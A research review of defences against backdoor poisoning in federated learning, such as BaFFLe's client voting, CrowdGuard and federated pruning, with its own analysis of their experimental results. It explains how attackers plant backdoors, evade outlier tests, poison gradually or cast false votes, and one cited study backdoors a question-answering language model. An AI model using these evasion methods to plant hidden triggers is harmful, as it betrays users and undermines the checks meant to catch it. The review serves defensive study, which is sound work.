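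Honest clients sometimes misjudge a model, and a few such errors can change the result of the vote. Suppose seven honest and three malicious clients vote, and five votes are needed to reject a model. If the malicious clients vote to reject a clean model, two false alarms from honest clients are enough to reject it. Rejecting a poisoned model takes votes from five of the seven honest clients, because the malicious clients will vote to accept it.

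Suppose each honest client raises a false alarm on 15% of clean rounds, independently of the others. This is about the server's false alarm rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments when it ran the test alone. With ten honest voters, a quorum of five would reject only 1% of clean rounds. If three of the ten were malicious and always voted to reject, it would reject 28%. Independence is a generous assumption, because an unusual but honest round may well look odd to several clients at once.

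If 10% of a large client population is malicious, at least three of the ten validators will be malicious in about 7% of rounds. In about one round in 600, at least five will be, and they could reject the model on their own.

Andreina and colleagues derive a general condition that allows for honest mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the share of honest clients who judge correctly. (The paper first introduces $\rho$ as the share who err, but its formulas only work with the opposite meaning.) On a clean round, the votes against the model come from the $m$ malicious clients and the $(1-\rho)(n-m)$ honest clients who are wrong. On a poisoned round, they come from the $\rho(n-m)$ honest clients who are right. A quorum works in both cases if

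$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) < q \le \rho(n-m)$$

With three malicious voters out of ten, the condition becomes 4 < $q$ ≤ 6 if six of the seven honest clients are right, so a quorum of five or six works. If only five are right, the condition becomes 5 < $q$ ≤ 5, which no quorum satisfies.

Later in the paper, Andreina and colleagues put the limit at 3.33 malicious voters out of ten when half of the honest clients err. That figure comes from the simpler requirement that $m$ be smaller than $\rho(n-m)$, which leaves out false alarms from honest clients. Their earlier condition would tolerate no malicious voters in this case. Even if all ten clients were honest, five would object to a clean model and five to a poisoned one, so counting votes could not separate the two. The limit of 3.33 also doesn't account for votes being whole numbers. With three malicious voters, the quorum would have to be above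 3 and no higher than 3.5, and no whole number lies in that range.

The full condition is probably too strict, because it uses the same $\rho$ for both kinds of mistake. Clients might miss half the poisoned models but object to only 15% of clean ones. With ten votes, a quorum of four would then tolerate two malicious voters on average, but no quorum would tolerate three.

### What the experiments found

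Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. They divided both datasets among the clients using a Dirichlet split with α = 0.9. In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client used model replacement to plant the striped-wall backdoor, and none of the validators had images of cars in front of such walls.

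On FEMNIST, the attacker relabelled an entire class as another. This attack is much easier to notice, since any client with examples of that class will see the model get them wrong. The FEMNIST results therefore provide little evidence about whether clients can detect a well-hidden backdoor.

In the main experiments, the attacker attacked a stable model, which on CIFAR-10 had more than 90% accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. Another 20 rounds filled the history, and the attacker then poisoned rounds 30, 35 and 40 of a 50-round run. Andreina and colleagues repeated this five times for each setting. They compared votes by the clients alone, a test by the server alone, and a combination in which the server had one vote alongside the ten clients.

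They also varied the server's share of the test data, from 1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 1% on FEMNIST, and split the rest among the clients. This left a CIFAR-10 client with 90 to 99 images on average. The table shows the range of results across these splits, with a quorum of five. A false positive is a clean round that the vote rejected, and a false negative is a poisoned round that it accepted.

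| Dataset | History length $\ell$ | False positives: clients | False positives: server | False positives: both | False negatives: clients | False negatives: server | False negatives: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 16.4–19.3% | 2.1–3.6% | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 11.4–19.3% | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0–2.1% | 2.1–16.8% | 0–3.2% | 20–60% | 0–40% | 0–20% |
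| FEMNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 20 | 0% | 0–17.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST | 30 | 0% | 1–22% | 0% | 0–10% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a history length of 20, every setup caught every injection. The clients' votes also kept false positives below 5%, the paper's main result. But Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing how the three lengths performed, and the neighbouring rows show how much the results depend on that choice. At 30, the clients alone missed up to 60% of injections on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest this may be because a longer history contains many small outliers, which make the new outlier look less exceptional.

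With a history length of 10, the test failed on FEMNIST, and the vote rejected no rounds, clean or poisoned. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the history being too short. But the attack mislabelled a whole class, so missing it every time looks more like a malfunction of the outlier test than a gradual loss of sensitivity. LOF can break down when many points coincide. That might have happened here if the model was stable and its predictions hardly changed between rounds, but this is only a guess.

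The server, testing alone, also caught every injection at a history length of 20. In this experiment, the clients' votes improved only the false-alarm rate, which fell from between 11% and 19% to below 5% on CIFAR-10. Some of that improvement may come from requiring five objections instead of one. A server with a stricter threshold would be the natural control, since it might also have produced fewer false alarms without missing an attack.

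Detection was less sensitive to the quorum than to the history length. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate was close to zero for any quorum up to seven, though lower quorums slightly increased false alarms. Andreina and colleagues recommend a quorum of five to seven. On FEMNIST, every quorum from three to nine worked perfectly because all the clients detected the attack.

These rates are based on very few attacks. Each setting had five runs with three injections each, or 15 in total, but fewer may have been scored. The printed averages and standard deviations are consistent with two scored injections per run, or ten in total, and with 140 clean rounds at a history length of 20. If BaFFLe actually missed 26% of attacks, it would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. A 100% detection rate on such a small sample is encouraging, but it can't rule out a miss rate high enough to matter to an attacker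 who can try many times.

*Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, Möllering's 2019 thesis and a forerunner of BaFFLe, used far more data and reported less favorable results. It also let clients compare the new model's errors with those of the previous ten models, but with a simpler test. A client computed the mean and standard deviation of an error measure over those ten models, and objected if the new value was too far from the mean.

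In the best setting, with a tolerance of two standard deviations, the clients caught about 80% of injections and rejected about 8% of clean rounds. With a tolerance of three, they caught 5.5% of injections and rejected 0.5% of clean rounds. The best setting included about 3,600 injections, from twelve runs of 3,000 rounds with an attack every tenth round.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Möllering started testing almost as soon as training began, when honest rounds change the model a lot, and used several semantic backdoors, including green cars and racing stripes. BaFFLe's outlier test may also be better. Still, the thesis suggests that error rates are less informative over a whole training run than BaFFLe's results would indicate, and it shows again that the outcome is sensitive to the threshold.

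Möllering also tried to detect backdoors by grouping images according to the neuron activity they cause. In a test on five clean and five poisoned models, this worked no better than chance, and Möllering did not pursue it further. BaFFLe does not require a particular test, so clients could base their votes on something other than error rates.

### Poisoning before the defence starts

BaFFLe accepts the first models in its history without checking them. To see what happens if an attacker has already poisoned the model, Andreina and colleagues trained models from scratch, poisoned them at rounds 100 and 300, and turned the defence on after about 500 rounds. They waited that long because honest rounds change the model so much early in training that the vote would reject many of them and slow training.

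On CIFAR-10, the ASR of both early backdoors dropped sharply within one round, as expected of backdoors planted in an immature model. FEMNIST showed a similar but less clear pattern because its model learned more slowly. The attacker then tried again every 15 rounds until round 680. BaFFLe caught all of these later injections except one on FEMNIST.

So early poisoning did not spoil the history in this test, but this result depends on both backdoors having disappeared by the time the voting began. The attacker had inserted them by ordinary model replacement and did not try to make them last. A more durable backdoor still present at round 500 would be part of what every client treats as normal.

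### An attacker who knows the test

An adaptive attacker knows how BaFFLe works, including the history length and the quorum. Andreina and colleagues gave this attacker a simple strategy on CIFAR-10. The attacker trains the poisoned model to misclassify the backdoor images while keeping its predictions on the attacker's clean images unchanged. It then runs BaFFLe's test on its own data. The experiment counted only injections that passed the attacker's own test.

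The server alone missed 33.3% of these injections when it held 10% or 1% of the data, and none when it held 5%. The clients alone missed 11.1% in one of the three divisions of the data. The server and clients together missed none. This fits the idea that an attacker can make the model work normally on familiar images but not on everyone else's. It is the paper's best evidence for having clients check for poisoning instead of relying on the server.

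But the samples are again very small. The rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine injections per division, so 33.3% would be three misses and 11.1% would be one. The clients alone also missed 11.1% of the non-adaptive injections in one division. They seem to have done about equally well against both attacks, but one miss more or less could be chance. If the combined setup's true miss rate were 10%, it would still catch all 27 injections about 6% of the time.

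The vote counts are also less reassuring than the detection rates. Most adaptive injections drew objections from at least five validators, which Andreina and colleagues take as support for a quorum of six. But five objections reach that quorum only if the server also objects. If three of the ten voters were malicious and each of the seven honest clients had an even chance of spotting a poisoned model, at least five of them would object only 23% of the time.

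This attacker used only one client's data. A stronger attacker who controls several clients could pool their images to better predict what the validators will see. An attacker could also choose a trigger that leaves clean errors unchanged, which would leave BaFFLe's test little or nothing to detect.

### What the voting costs

Most of the overhead comes from sending the history. Each model in the experiments takes up about 10 MB, so a history length of 20 adds about 200 MB to a client's download each time the server selects it. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to about 20 MB. With 100 clients and ten selected per round, each client takes part about twice in 20 rounds and would download about 40 MB of compressed history over that period. The actual total should be somewhat lower, because a client that is selected again soon needs only the models it missed.

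The overhead grows with the model's size. At 1 GB per model, the same history would be about 20 GB before compression, which is a lot to send to a phone.

The implementation uses the same clients for voting and training, which avoids an extra exchange of messages in each round. A selected client first tests the model that the previous round produced. If the model passes, the client trains it and returns an update. If it fails, the client returns a rejection without training. Clients can therefore start training without waiting for the others' votes, but if the majority rejects the model, the work of those who approved it is wasted. Using the same clients also lets a malicious client submit a poisoned update and vote in the same round. Andreina and colleagues note that choosing the two groups independently may reduce the opportunities for attack but would require more communication.

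## When does client feedback fail, and what do later schemes change?

Client voting stops a backdoor only if the backdoor causes mistakes on the clients' own images and enough honest clients report them. Experiments have confirmed some of the ways this can fail, while others are so far supported only by argument. Later schemes let clients examine more than error rates, but some require clients to share their individual models or trust special hardware.

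### Backdoors that leave clean errors unchanged

BaFFLe's clients look only at the model's final predictions, so an attacker has a strong incentive to keep those correct on ordinary images. To avoid detection, the attacker must preserve accuracy within each class as well as overall, because the clients compare errors class by class.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against an attacker whose training objective also penalised unusual-looking updates. The attack success rate was 80% with BaFFLe and 0% with CrowdGuard, the paper's own defence.

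This experiment shows that the vote can fail, but the conditions were unfavourable to BaFFLe. Rieger and colleagues started from round 100 and allowed 30 clean rounds before the attack, whereas Andreina and colleagues waited until about round 500 for the model to settle. Rieger and colleagues also don't specify BaFFLe's quorum or history length.

### Clients without the right images

A client with no pictures of cars can't notice that a new model labels cars as birds. If few voters have such pictures, the vote may fall short of the quorum even when every voter is honest. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, since Andreina and colleagues used only one Dirichlet split, with α = 0.9. In *BackFed*, a set of standardised tests for attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that papers in this field use α values from 0.2 to 0.9.

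Under a Dirichlet distribution with ten classes and an α of 0.9, about 10% of clients would have cars in less than 1% of their images, which is practically none for a BaFFLe client with 90 to 99 images. The share of such clients rises to 23% at an α of 0.5 and 46% at 0.2. At 0.2, in nearly 30% of rounds, fewer than five of ten randomly chosen voters would have a usable number of car images. Those rounds could not reach a quorum of five unless the backdoor also caused errors in other classes.

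Strongly non-IID data should also cause more false alarms. If most of the clients selected for a round have photographs of dogs, their honest updates may make the model temporarily worse at recognising ships. Andreina and colleagues did not test this either.

An older scheme, from *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2020), addresses the problem of missing classes. Clients test the accuracy of one another's models on their own data. According to Rieger and colleagues, they also tell the server how many examples of each class they have, so that it can choose suitable validators for each model. This makes the votes better informed but shows the server the mix of classes in every client's data.

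In Rieger and colleagues' main comparison, the scheme did not stop the attack, which had a success rate of 100%. Clean accuracy was 61.2%, close to the 62.0% of an unattacked model. They blame the scheme's assumption that a backdoor lowers accuracy. But each client in this test had images of only one class, so many validators would have had no cars to test on. That could also explain the failure, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

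### Dishonest votes

Andreina and colleagues calculated how many malicious voters BaFFLe can tolerate, but their experiments did not test dishonest voting. Rieger and colleagues tested it with 20 clients who vote on each of the 20 models they trained. Nine clients are malicious and vote to accept every model. If all 11 honest clients recognise a poisoned model, a simple majority rejects it. If one honest client fails to recognise it, only ten of the 20 votes are against the model, and it is accepted.

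In the experiment, one such mistake reduced the share of poisoned models that the majority caught from 100% to 88.9% (eight of the nine), and two mistakes reduced it to 77.8%. The votes were on individual clients' models, but the same arithmetic applies to votes on the global model.

### Slow poisoning

BaFFLe's clients compare each change in the model with earlier changes, so an attacker might be able to plant a backdoor in small steps. The hypothetical client in the previous section caught a model that labelled five more cars as birds than its predecessor had. Suppose the attacker instead adds one such mistake per round. The first step would get an outlier score of 0.97, just below the threshold of 1.00, and the client would accept the model. The accepted change would become part of the history, making the next identical step look even more normal. After five such steps, the model would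 make the same five extra mistakes.

Andreina and colleagues tested only attacks that plant the whole backdoor in one round, so this argument is still untested for BaFFLe. There is some related evidence, however. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defence's small errors add up over long training until the model has a backdoor. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) also say in *Fed-CBE* that screening clients' contributions does not work against attackers who poison the model gradually over many rounds.

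A client could compare each new model with a fixed older one, which would reveal the accumulated change. But honest training also changes the model over time, so the client would have to distinguish slow poisoning from ordinary learning.

### What votes and old models can reveal

Even a one-bit vote could help a dishonest server learn about a client's data. Suppose the server alters a model so that it makes mistakes only on cars, then asks clients to validate it. Clients with many pictures of cars will be more likely to object than clients with none. Rieger and colleagues raise the general risk of such fake validation requests but do not demonstrate an attack.

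BaFFLe's server collects each client's vote separately, but it only needs to know whether the number of objections reaches the quorum. It could therefore use secure aggregation to count the votes without learning who objected. The count would still reveal a client's vote if the server sent an altered model to that client alone and already knew how the others would vote.

The history of earlier models could also reveal information about clients' training data. A client normally receives the global model only when the server selects it, but a BaFFLe validator receives a series of accepted models. The difference between two successive models is the combined update of the clients who trained in that round. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that used a model's weights and gradients to recover training examples or find out whether a particular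 record was in the training data.

Averaging makes it harder to attribute such information to one client, so Rieger and colleagues leave attacks on the aggregated model out of their analysis. But a series of models may also show how the clients' data is changing, which *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (2024) treats as a privacy problem in itself. Andreina and colleagues did not measure how much BaFFLe's history would reveal.

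### How CrowdGuard looks inside the models

CrowdGuard assumes that a backdoor must change how some neurons behave, even if the final predictions on ordinary images stay the same. Clients therefore compare the outputs of every layer instead of counting errors. They examine each client's model before the server averages the models, whereas BaFFLe deliberately avoids examining individual models. The server can then remove the poisoned models and keep the honest clients' models, but clients can no longer hide their individual models by revealing only the sum.

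Each validating client runs its own images through all the local models and the current global model. For every image and layer, it measures how far a local model's output is from the global model's. It then divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own local model, which it knows to be honest. If $r$ is the resulting ratio, the score is

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{sign}(r-1)\,(r-1)^2$$

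Suppose the distance is 0.20 for the client's own model, 0.22 for another honest model and 0.50 for a poisoned one. The ratios to the client's own distance are 1.1 and 2.5. Subtracting 1 and squaring gives scores of 0.01 and 2.25, which makes the poisoned model stand out much more clearly. The client averages the scores within each class, because images of the same class pass through the network in similar ways. It does all of this twice, using one distance that reflects the size of a change in the layer's output and another that reflects its direction.

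The client has a long list of scores for each model. It reduces each list to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the lists differ most. If most clients are honest, the median should belong to an honest model, and honest models should be spread similarly above and below it. The client runs several statistical tests for differences between the two sides and for outliers. If any test detects either, the client divides the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the tests on the rest. This repetition helps when several attackers plant different backdoors, because the poisoned models may not all end up in the same cluster.

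### Counting votes when some clients lie

Each client sends the server a list with one vote per model. The server divides the lists into two clusters by similarity and discards the smaller one, which should remove the most obviously dishonest clients. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster. Occasional mistakes by honest clients therefore do not affect the result, as long as enough others submit the correct list.

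Rieger and colleagues tested five combinations of lies and honest mistakes, and the full procedure caught every poisoned model in all of them. Neither step was enough on its own. Clustering alone missed every poisoned model when some malicious clients accepted everything and the others rejected everything. Choosing the most common list alone missed them all in two tests where two honest clients made a mistake. Those mistakes would have left only nine identical honest lists, which the nine malicious clients could match.

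The tests do not appear to include a subtler strategy, in which malicious clients vote honestly on every model except one they want to protect. Rieger and colleagues argue that the second step would handle this, but that would depend on how often honest clients disagree with each other.

### Why CrowdGuard needs trusted hardware

In CrowdGuard, every validating client tests the other clients' models, which could reveal those clients' training data. The server therefore sends the models to a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the validating client's processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The client puts its own data into this area, where the tests run, and only the votes come out. The server also handles the models in a protected area, and each side checks that the other's area is running the expected program before sending anything.

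This hardware protects the models, but a malicious client can run the correct program on manipulated data to get the votes it wants. The server therefore still has to cluster the votes.

Clients must also trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from such processors through *side channels*, such as traces that a program leaves in memory caches. Rieger and colleagues argue that known attacks leak less than 100 bytes per second, too little to steal a whole model. But an encryption key is much smaller than a model, and they acknowledge that a stolen key could break the protection completely. Their security analysis excludes side-channel attacks.

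On the protected processor, a client took 29.5 seconds on average to test 20 models, compared with 18.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. That seems acceptable for a group of hospitals, the kind of setting Rieger and colleagues have in mind. It is less practical for phones, partly because every validating client needs a new set of models in each round, whereas BaFFLe's clients can keep and reuse old global models.

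Using only some clients as validators would reduce the overhead, but a random selection might have a malicious majority. With 50 validators chosen from 1,000 clients, this risk is negligible if few clients are malicious, but it grows as the malicious share approaches one half.

### How convincing are CrowdGuard's results?

The main experiment used 20 clients with 2,560 CIFAR-10 images each. Nine were malicious and planted a semantic backdoor. CrowdGuard identified all nine poisoned models and all 11 honest ones. This reduced the ASR from 80% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 62.0%, the same as without an attack. CrowdGuard also made no mistakes with other triggers, with two backdoors at once, on handwritten digits, or when 49 of 100 clients were malicious. In one test, ten clients each had images of a different class, and CrowdGuard still found the four attackers.

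The one exception was the first round of training from a random model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table shows that it rejected all the honest models. The ASR still stayed at 0%, and detection was perfect from the next round onwards.

These results are much better than BaFFLe's, especially on strongly non-IID data. But because the scores are perfect in almost every test, the experiments show little about where the method begins to fail. In the main comparison of defences, which covers a single round, every reported ASR is 0%, 80% or 100%, so Rieger and colleagues may have measured it on very few backdoor images. If each client in the 100-client test had 2,560 images, the test would need 256,000, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Many clients must have shared images, which probably made the honest models more alike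 than they would be in practice.

Rieger and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. Some kept their model's weights close to the global model's, while others trained an honest model first and tried to imitate its layer outputs. Neither approach worked, and Rieger and colleagues say an attacker who tries too hard to hide fails to plant the backdoor even in its own model. They think both failed mainly because attackers can't adapt to other clients' data. As with BaFFLe, malicious clients could weaken this protection by pooling their images, and nine clients with different classes would cover all but one of CIFAR-10's ten.

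### Client-side checks from 2025 and 2026

Some newer checks protect clients from a dishonest server. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server plants a backdoor in a question-answering language model after honest training has finished. As a possible defence, each client keeps earlier global models and measures how much the weights have changed in the first five and last five layers. The client needs no labelled data and never sees another client's model. The check can catch a large change, but an attacker who knows about it can keep the change small.

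*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies attacks in which the server alters the global model so that clients' updates reveal their training data. To detect this, clients look for unusual losses and gradients while they train. The altered model's accuracy on a client's data collapses, so the manipulation is fairly easy to notice. A backdoored model is designed to keep working normally, so this check would probably be less useful against backdoors.

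*Your Neighbors Know* (2026) moves backdoor detection to decentralised learning, where neighbouring clients do the checking. Clients no longer need to trust a central server, but each one depends on having enough honest neighbours.

### What rejecting a round achieves

Rejecting a round blocks a new backdoor but leaves any backdoor already in the previous model. CrowdGuard has a similar limitation, because its clients measure differences from the current global model. If that model already has a backdoor, honest clients' models also start with it, and it won't make any of them stand out.

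Voting could even block a repair. BaFFLe's outlier test does not distinguish between rising and falling errors, so clients might reject a model because someone has just removed a backdoor from it. The server would probably have to suspend the vote during the repair and then build a new history.

Some defences therefore act after a backdoor has entered the model. *Never Too Late Tracing and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* starts from a captured example of an attack and compares how successive models respond to it. The method identified the round of the attack with about 80% accuracy and the attackers with about 50%. Repairing the model reduced its performance by 5% to 6%. In Fed-CBE, clients try to remove the backdoor by disrupting the model's parameters. Li and colleagues warn that such repairs often reduce accuracy considerably, because the backdoor and the ordinary task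 depend on many of the same parameters.

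## Does pruning dormant neurons remove a backdoor?

Fine-pruning deletes a model's dormant neurons, which the defender finds with its own clean images. A federated server may have no such images, so Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the clients measure each neuron's activity on their own data and vote on which neurons to delete. In their tests on handwritten digits, this method removed fewer than half of the backdoors. The results improved considerably when the server also deleted unusually large weights, at least in the small networks they used.

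### How the clients choose the neurons

After training, each client runs its own training images through the global model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. A neuron here means a filter, which responds to one visual feature anywhere in the image. To calculate a filter's average activation, the client adds up its outputs across each image and averages the sums over all its images.

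If the server averaged these activations over all clients, a single dishonest client could control the result. If two honest clients report 0.1 for a neuron and a malicious one reports 100, the average is 33.4, which makes a dormant neuron look active. Exact activations might also reveal something about a client's images. Wu and colleagues therefore have clients send less information, in one of two ways.

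With the *ranking vote*, each client ranks the neurons by activity and the server averages the ranks. With the *majority vote*, the server announces a pruning rate, such as 50%. Each client then marks that share of the neurons, the least active, with a 0 (prune) and the rest with a 1 (keep), and the server adds up the votes. Under both rules, the server deletes neurons one at a time, starting with those the clients found least active.

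The 2020 paper is ambiguous about the pruning order. It numbers the neurons from least to most active but then has the server prune in "decreasing order of the global dormant ranking", which could mean starting at either end. The revised version, *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), states that the server prunes neurons with smaller activations first, which is the only order that makes sense for this defence.

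### An example with one dishonest client

In this invented example, a layer has four neurons. Neuron D belongs to the backdoor and hardly responds to clean images. Clients 1 and 2 are honest, while client 3 is malicious and wants to protect D. Rank 1 is the least active neuron, and the pruning rate for the majority vote is 50%.

| | A | B | C | D (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1, average activation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
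| Client 2, average activation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Client 1, rank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Client 2, rank | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Client 3, false rank | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Average rank** | 3.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Client 1, vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 2, vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client 3, false vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Votes to keep** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules give the pruning order C, D, B, A. Without the lie, the ranking vote would have put D first. The lie keeps the backdoor in the model only if the server stops after pruning one neuron.

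The pruning rate also affects the outcome. At 25%, each client can mark only one neuron for deletion. The honest clients both mark D and client 3 marks C, so D gets one vote to keep it and C gets two. The server now prunes D first, even though client 3 lied. Wu and colleagues found that rates between 30% and 70% worked well, but the server can't know the best rate in advance. It may have to try several, each requiring another round of communication.

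A false ranking can do more damage in a larger layer because a dishonest client can move a neuron from rank 1 to, say, rank 50 instead of rank 4. The majority vote was introduced for this reason. Even so, one dishonest client among ten could raise the average rank of a completely dormant neuron only from 1 to 5.9, and four could raise it to 20.6. In the main digit experiments, the server deleted 30 to 40 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it would still have deleted that one. If the backdoor's neurons are dormant on honest clients' images, a few false rankings should rarely prevent their deletion.

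Both rules use only totals, so the server could collect the rankings or votes through secure aggregation without seeing any individual client's. But then it could not check that each client's numbers are valid. Unless the protocol required clients to prove that their numbers are within the allowed range, a malicious client could submit a rank of 5,000 in a layer of 50 neurons, much as it boosts its update in model replacement.

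### When the server stops pruning

The server measures clean accuracy on a small validation set as it deletes neurons and stops when accuracy drops too far. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used server-held data and stopped when accuracy fell by more than one percentage point between two measurements. If the server has no representative data, it can send the pruning order to the clients, who test the model at different pruning rates and report its accuracy. This takes an extra round of communication and gives malicious clients another chance to lie, for example by reporting low accuracy to make the server stop early.

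The server can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so it stops pruning without confirming that the backdoor is gone. In the digit classifier, it could delete more than 30 of the 50 neurons without affecting clean accuracy or the backdoor. With further pruning, a backdoor that turned nines into twos collapsed before clean accuracy fell, but one that turned nines into zeros collapsed only afterwards, too late for the server to remove it. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to neurons that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

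### Deleting extreme weights and retraining

Because pruning often leaves the backdoor working, Wu and colleagues added a step that the server can carry out alone. They assume that once the redundant neurons are gone, more neurons raise the score of the correct label than that of the attacker's. Suppose ten neurons each add one point to the model's score for "9", and two backdoor neurons add to its score for "1". To change the answer to "1", those two must add more than five points each, which requires unusually large weights or inputs. The server therefore normalises the model's inputs and looks for outliers among the weights of the pruned layer.

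If the weights in this layer have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the server keeps a weight $w$ only if

$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \le w \le \mu + \Delta\sigma$$

and sets all other weights to zero. With a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.10 and $\Delta$ = 3, the permitted range is −0.28 to 0.32. A weight of 0.45 becomes 0, not 0.32. The server starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it step by step until clean accuracy begins to suffer.

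Targeting large weights doesn't work if the backdoor can use many neurons. For example, eleven neurons that each add one point to the score for "1" would outweigh ten that each add one point to the score for "9", without any large weights. The server therefore prunes dormant neurons first, so that the attacker has fewer to use.

Deleting neurons and weights lowers clean accuracy, so the server can fine-tune the pruned model through ordinary federated training, which usually took about ten rounds. Malicious clients can take part in these rounds, and the attack success rate rises again along with clean accuracy. Any fine-tuning is therefore done after pruning and before the server removes extreme weights.

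### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiments used MNIST digits and ten clients, each with images of only three of the ten digits. All ten clients took part in every round, and the attacker used model replacement with a small pixel trigger. Wu and colleagues tested 18 attack targets, nine in which the backdoor made the model classify a 9 as another digit and nine in which it did the reverse. Without a defence, clean accuracy was about 98% and the ASR was nearly 100%.

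The table combines results from both versions of the paper. The averages for pruning alone come from the individual results that Wu and colleagues list.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Targets with an ASR below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning only, ranking vote | 95.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 18 |
| Pruning only, majority vote | 95.8% | 61.3% | 7 of 18 |
| Extreme weights only, layers of 8 and 16 neurons | 98.2% | 3.2% | 16 of 18 |
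| Extreme weights only, layers of 20 and 50 neurons | 97.5% | 42.5% | 3 of 18 |
| Pruning, then extreme weights | 94.4% | 8.4% | 13 of 18 |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then extreme weights | 96.9% | 4.7% | 15 of 18 |

Pruning alone either worked almost completely or hardly at all, leaving the attack success rate (ASR) below 7% or above 97% for every target. In the 13 cases where the ranking vote failed, the backdoor still worked nearly every time even though the server had deleted at least 30 of the 50 neurons. In one of these cases, clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.6% while the ASR stayed at 100%. The majority vote succeeded on the same five targets as the ranking vote and on two more, which is too small a difference to show that it is better.

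The target digit clearly matters, but it does not determine the result alone. For the backdoor that turned nines into ones, pruning with the ranking vote reduced the ASR to 0.4% in this experiment. When Wu and colleagues tried the same backdoor with triggers of one, three, five, seven and nine pixels, pruning worked only against the nine-pixel trigger and left the ASR above 96% for the other four. The server stopped after 22 to 34 deletions in that test, compared with 37 in the main one, so further pruning might have removed some of these backdoors. Removing extreme weights then brought the ASR below 2% for three of the five triggers but left it at 33% to 35% for the other two. These tests used a fixed $\Delta$ of 3, and Wu and colleagues expect that adjusting it to each model would have worked better.

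Removing extreme weights worked well on its own in the small network and hardly reduced clean accuracy. In the larger network, the attack success rate afterwards ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%, depending on the target. One would expect this if the larger network had enough spare neurons for the backdoor to work without large weights.

Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked much better than pruning alone. It lowered average clean accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and the average ASR was below 5%. But three of the 18 backdoors still had an ASR between 14% and 27%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try an input several times.

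The individual figures also vary for reasons other than the defence. For example, pruning alone reduced the ASR of the backdoor that turned nines into threes to 7% or less, but the ASR was still 37% in the experiment that combined pruning with the removal of extreme weights. Removing those weights is unlikely to have restored the backdoor. The two experiments started from models with slightly different accuracies, so they probably used separately trained models. If each figure comes from a single training run, differences between individual targets may be largely due to chance.

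### Results on clothing and photographs

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST attack used a one-pixel trigger and one malicious client in ten. On CIFAR-10, they used the distributed attack DBA with four malicious clients in ten. The table shows averages over nine targets per dataset.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR |
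|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 99.7% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Pruning only | 82.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| Pruning, then extreme weights | 82.5% | 1.9% | 71.1% | 13.0% |
| Pruning, fine-tuning, then extreme weights | 86.4% | 6.4% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

Pruning alone brought the ASR below 10% for six of the nine Fashion-MNIST targets, a larger share than on MNIST, but it also lowered clean accuracy by more than five percentage points. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy but partly restored the backdoor, and the ASR for three targets ended up between 10% and 18%.

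On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning added 0.4 points of clean accuracy but raised the average ASR from 13% to 33%. For five of the nine targets, the final ASR was about 40% to 50%, even though the server removed extreme weights after fine-tuning. Four of the ten clients were malicious, so the fine-tuning rounds probably taught the model the backdoor again. In practice, the server's operator would have seen only the gain in clean accuracy and would have had no reason to skip fine-tuning.

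The undefended CIFAR-10 model was also fairly weak, with a clean accuracy of 72%. Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on a CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy above 90%. A model that accurate may have fewer unneeded filters, so pruning might reduce its accuracy by more than the small amount seen here.

### What the 2022 version added

The revised paper uses the same method but calls the ranking vote *rank aggregation-based pruning* and the majority vote *majority voting-based pruning*. It adds the full results for removing extreme weights in the larger digit network. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the ASR did not decrease at all in that network, but in the later results it fell to 42.5% on average, with large differences between targets.

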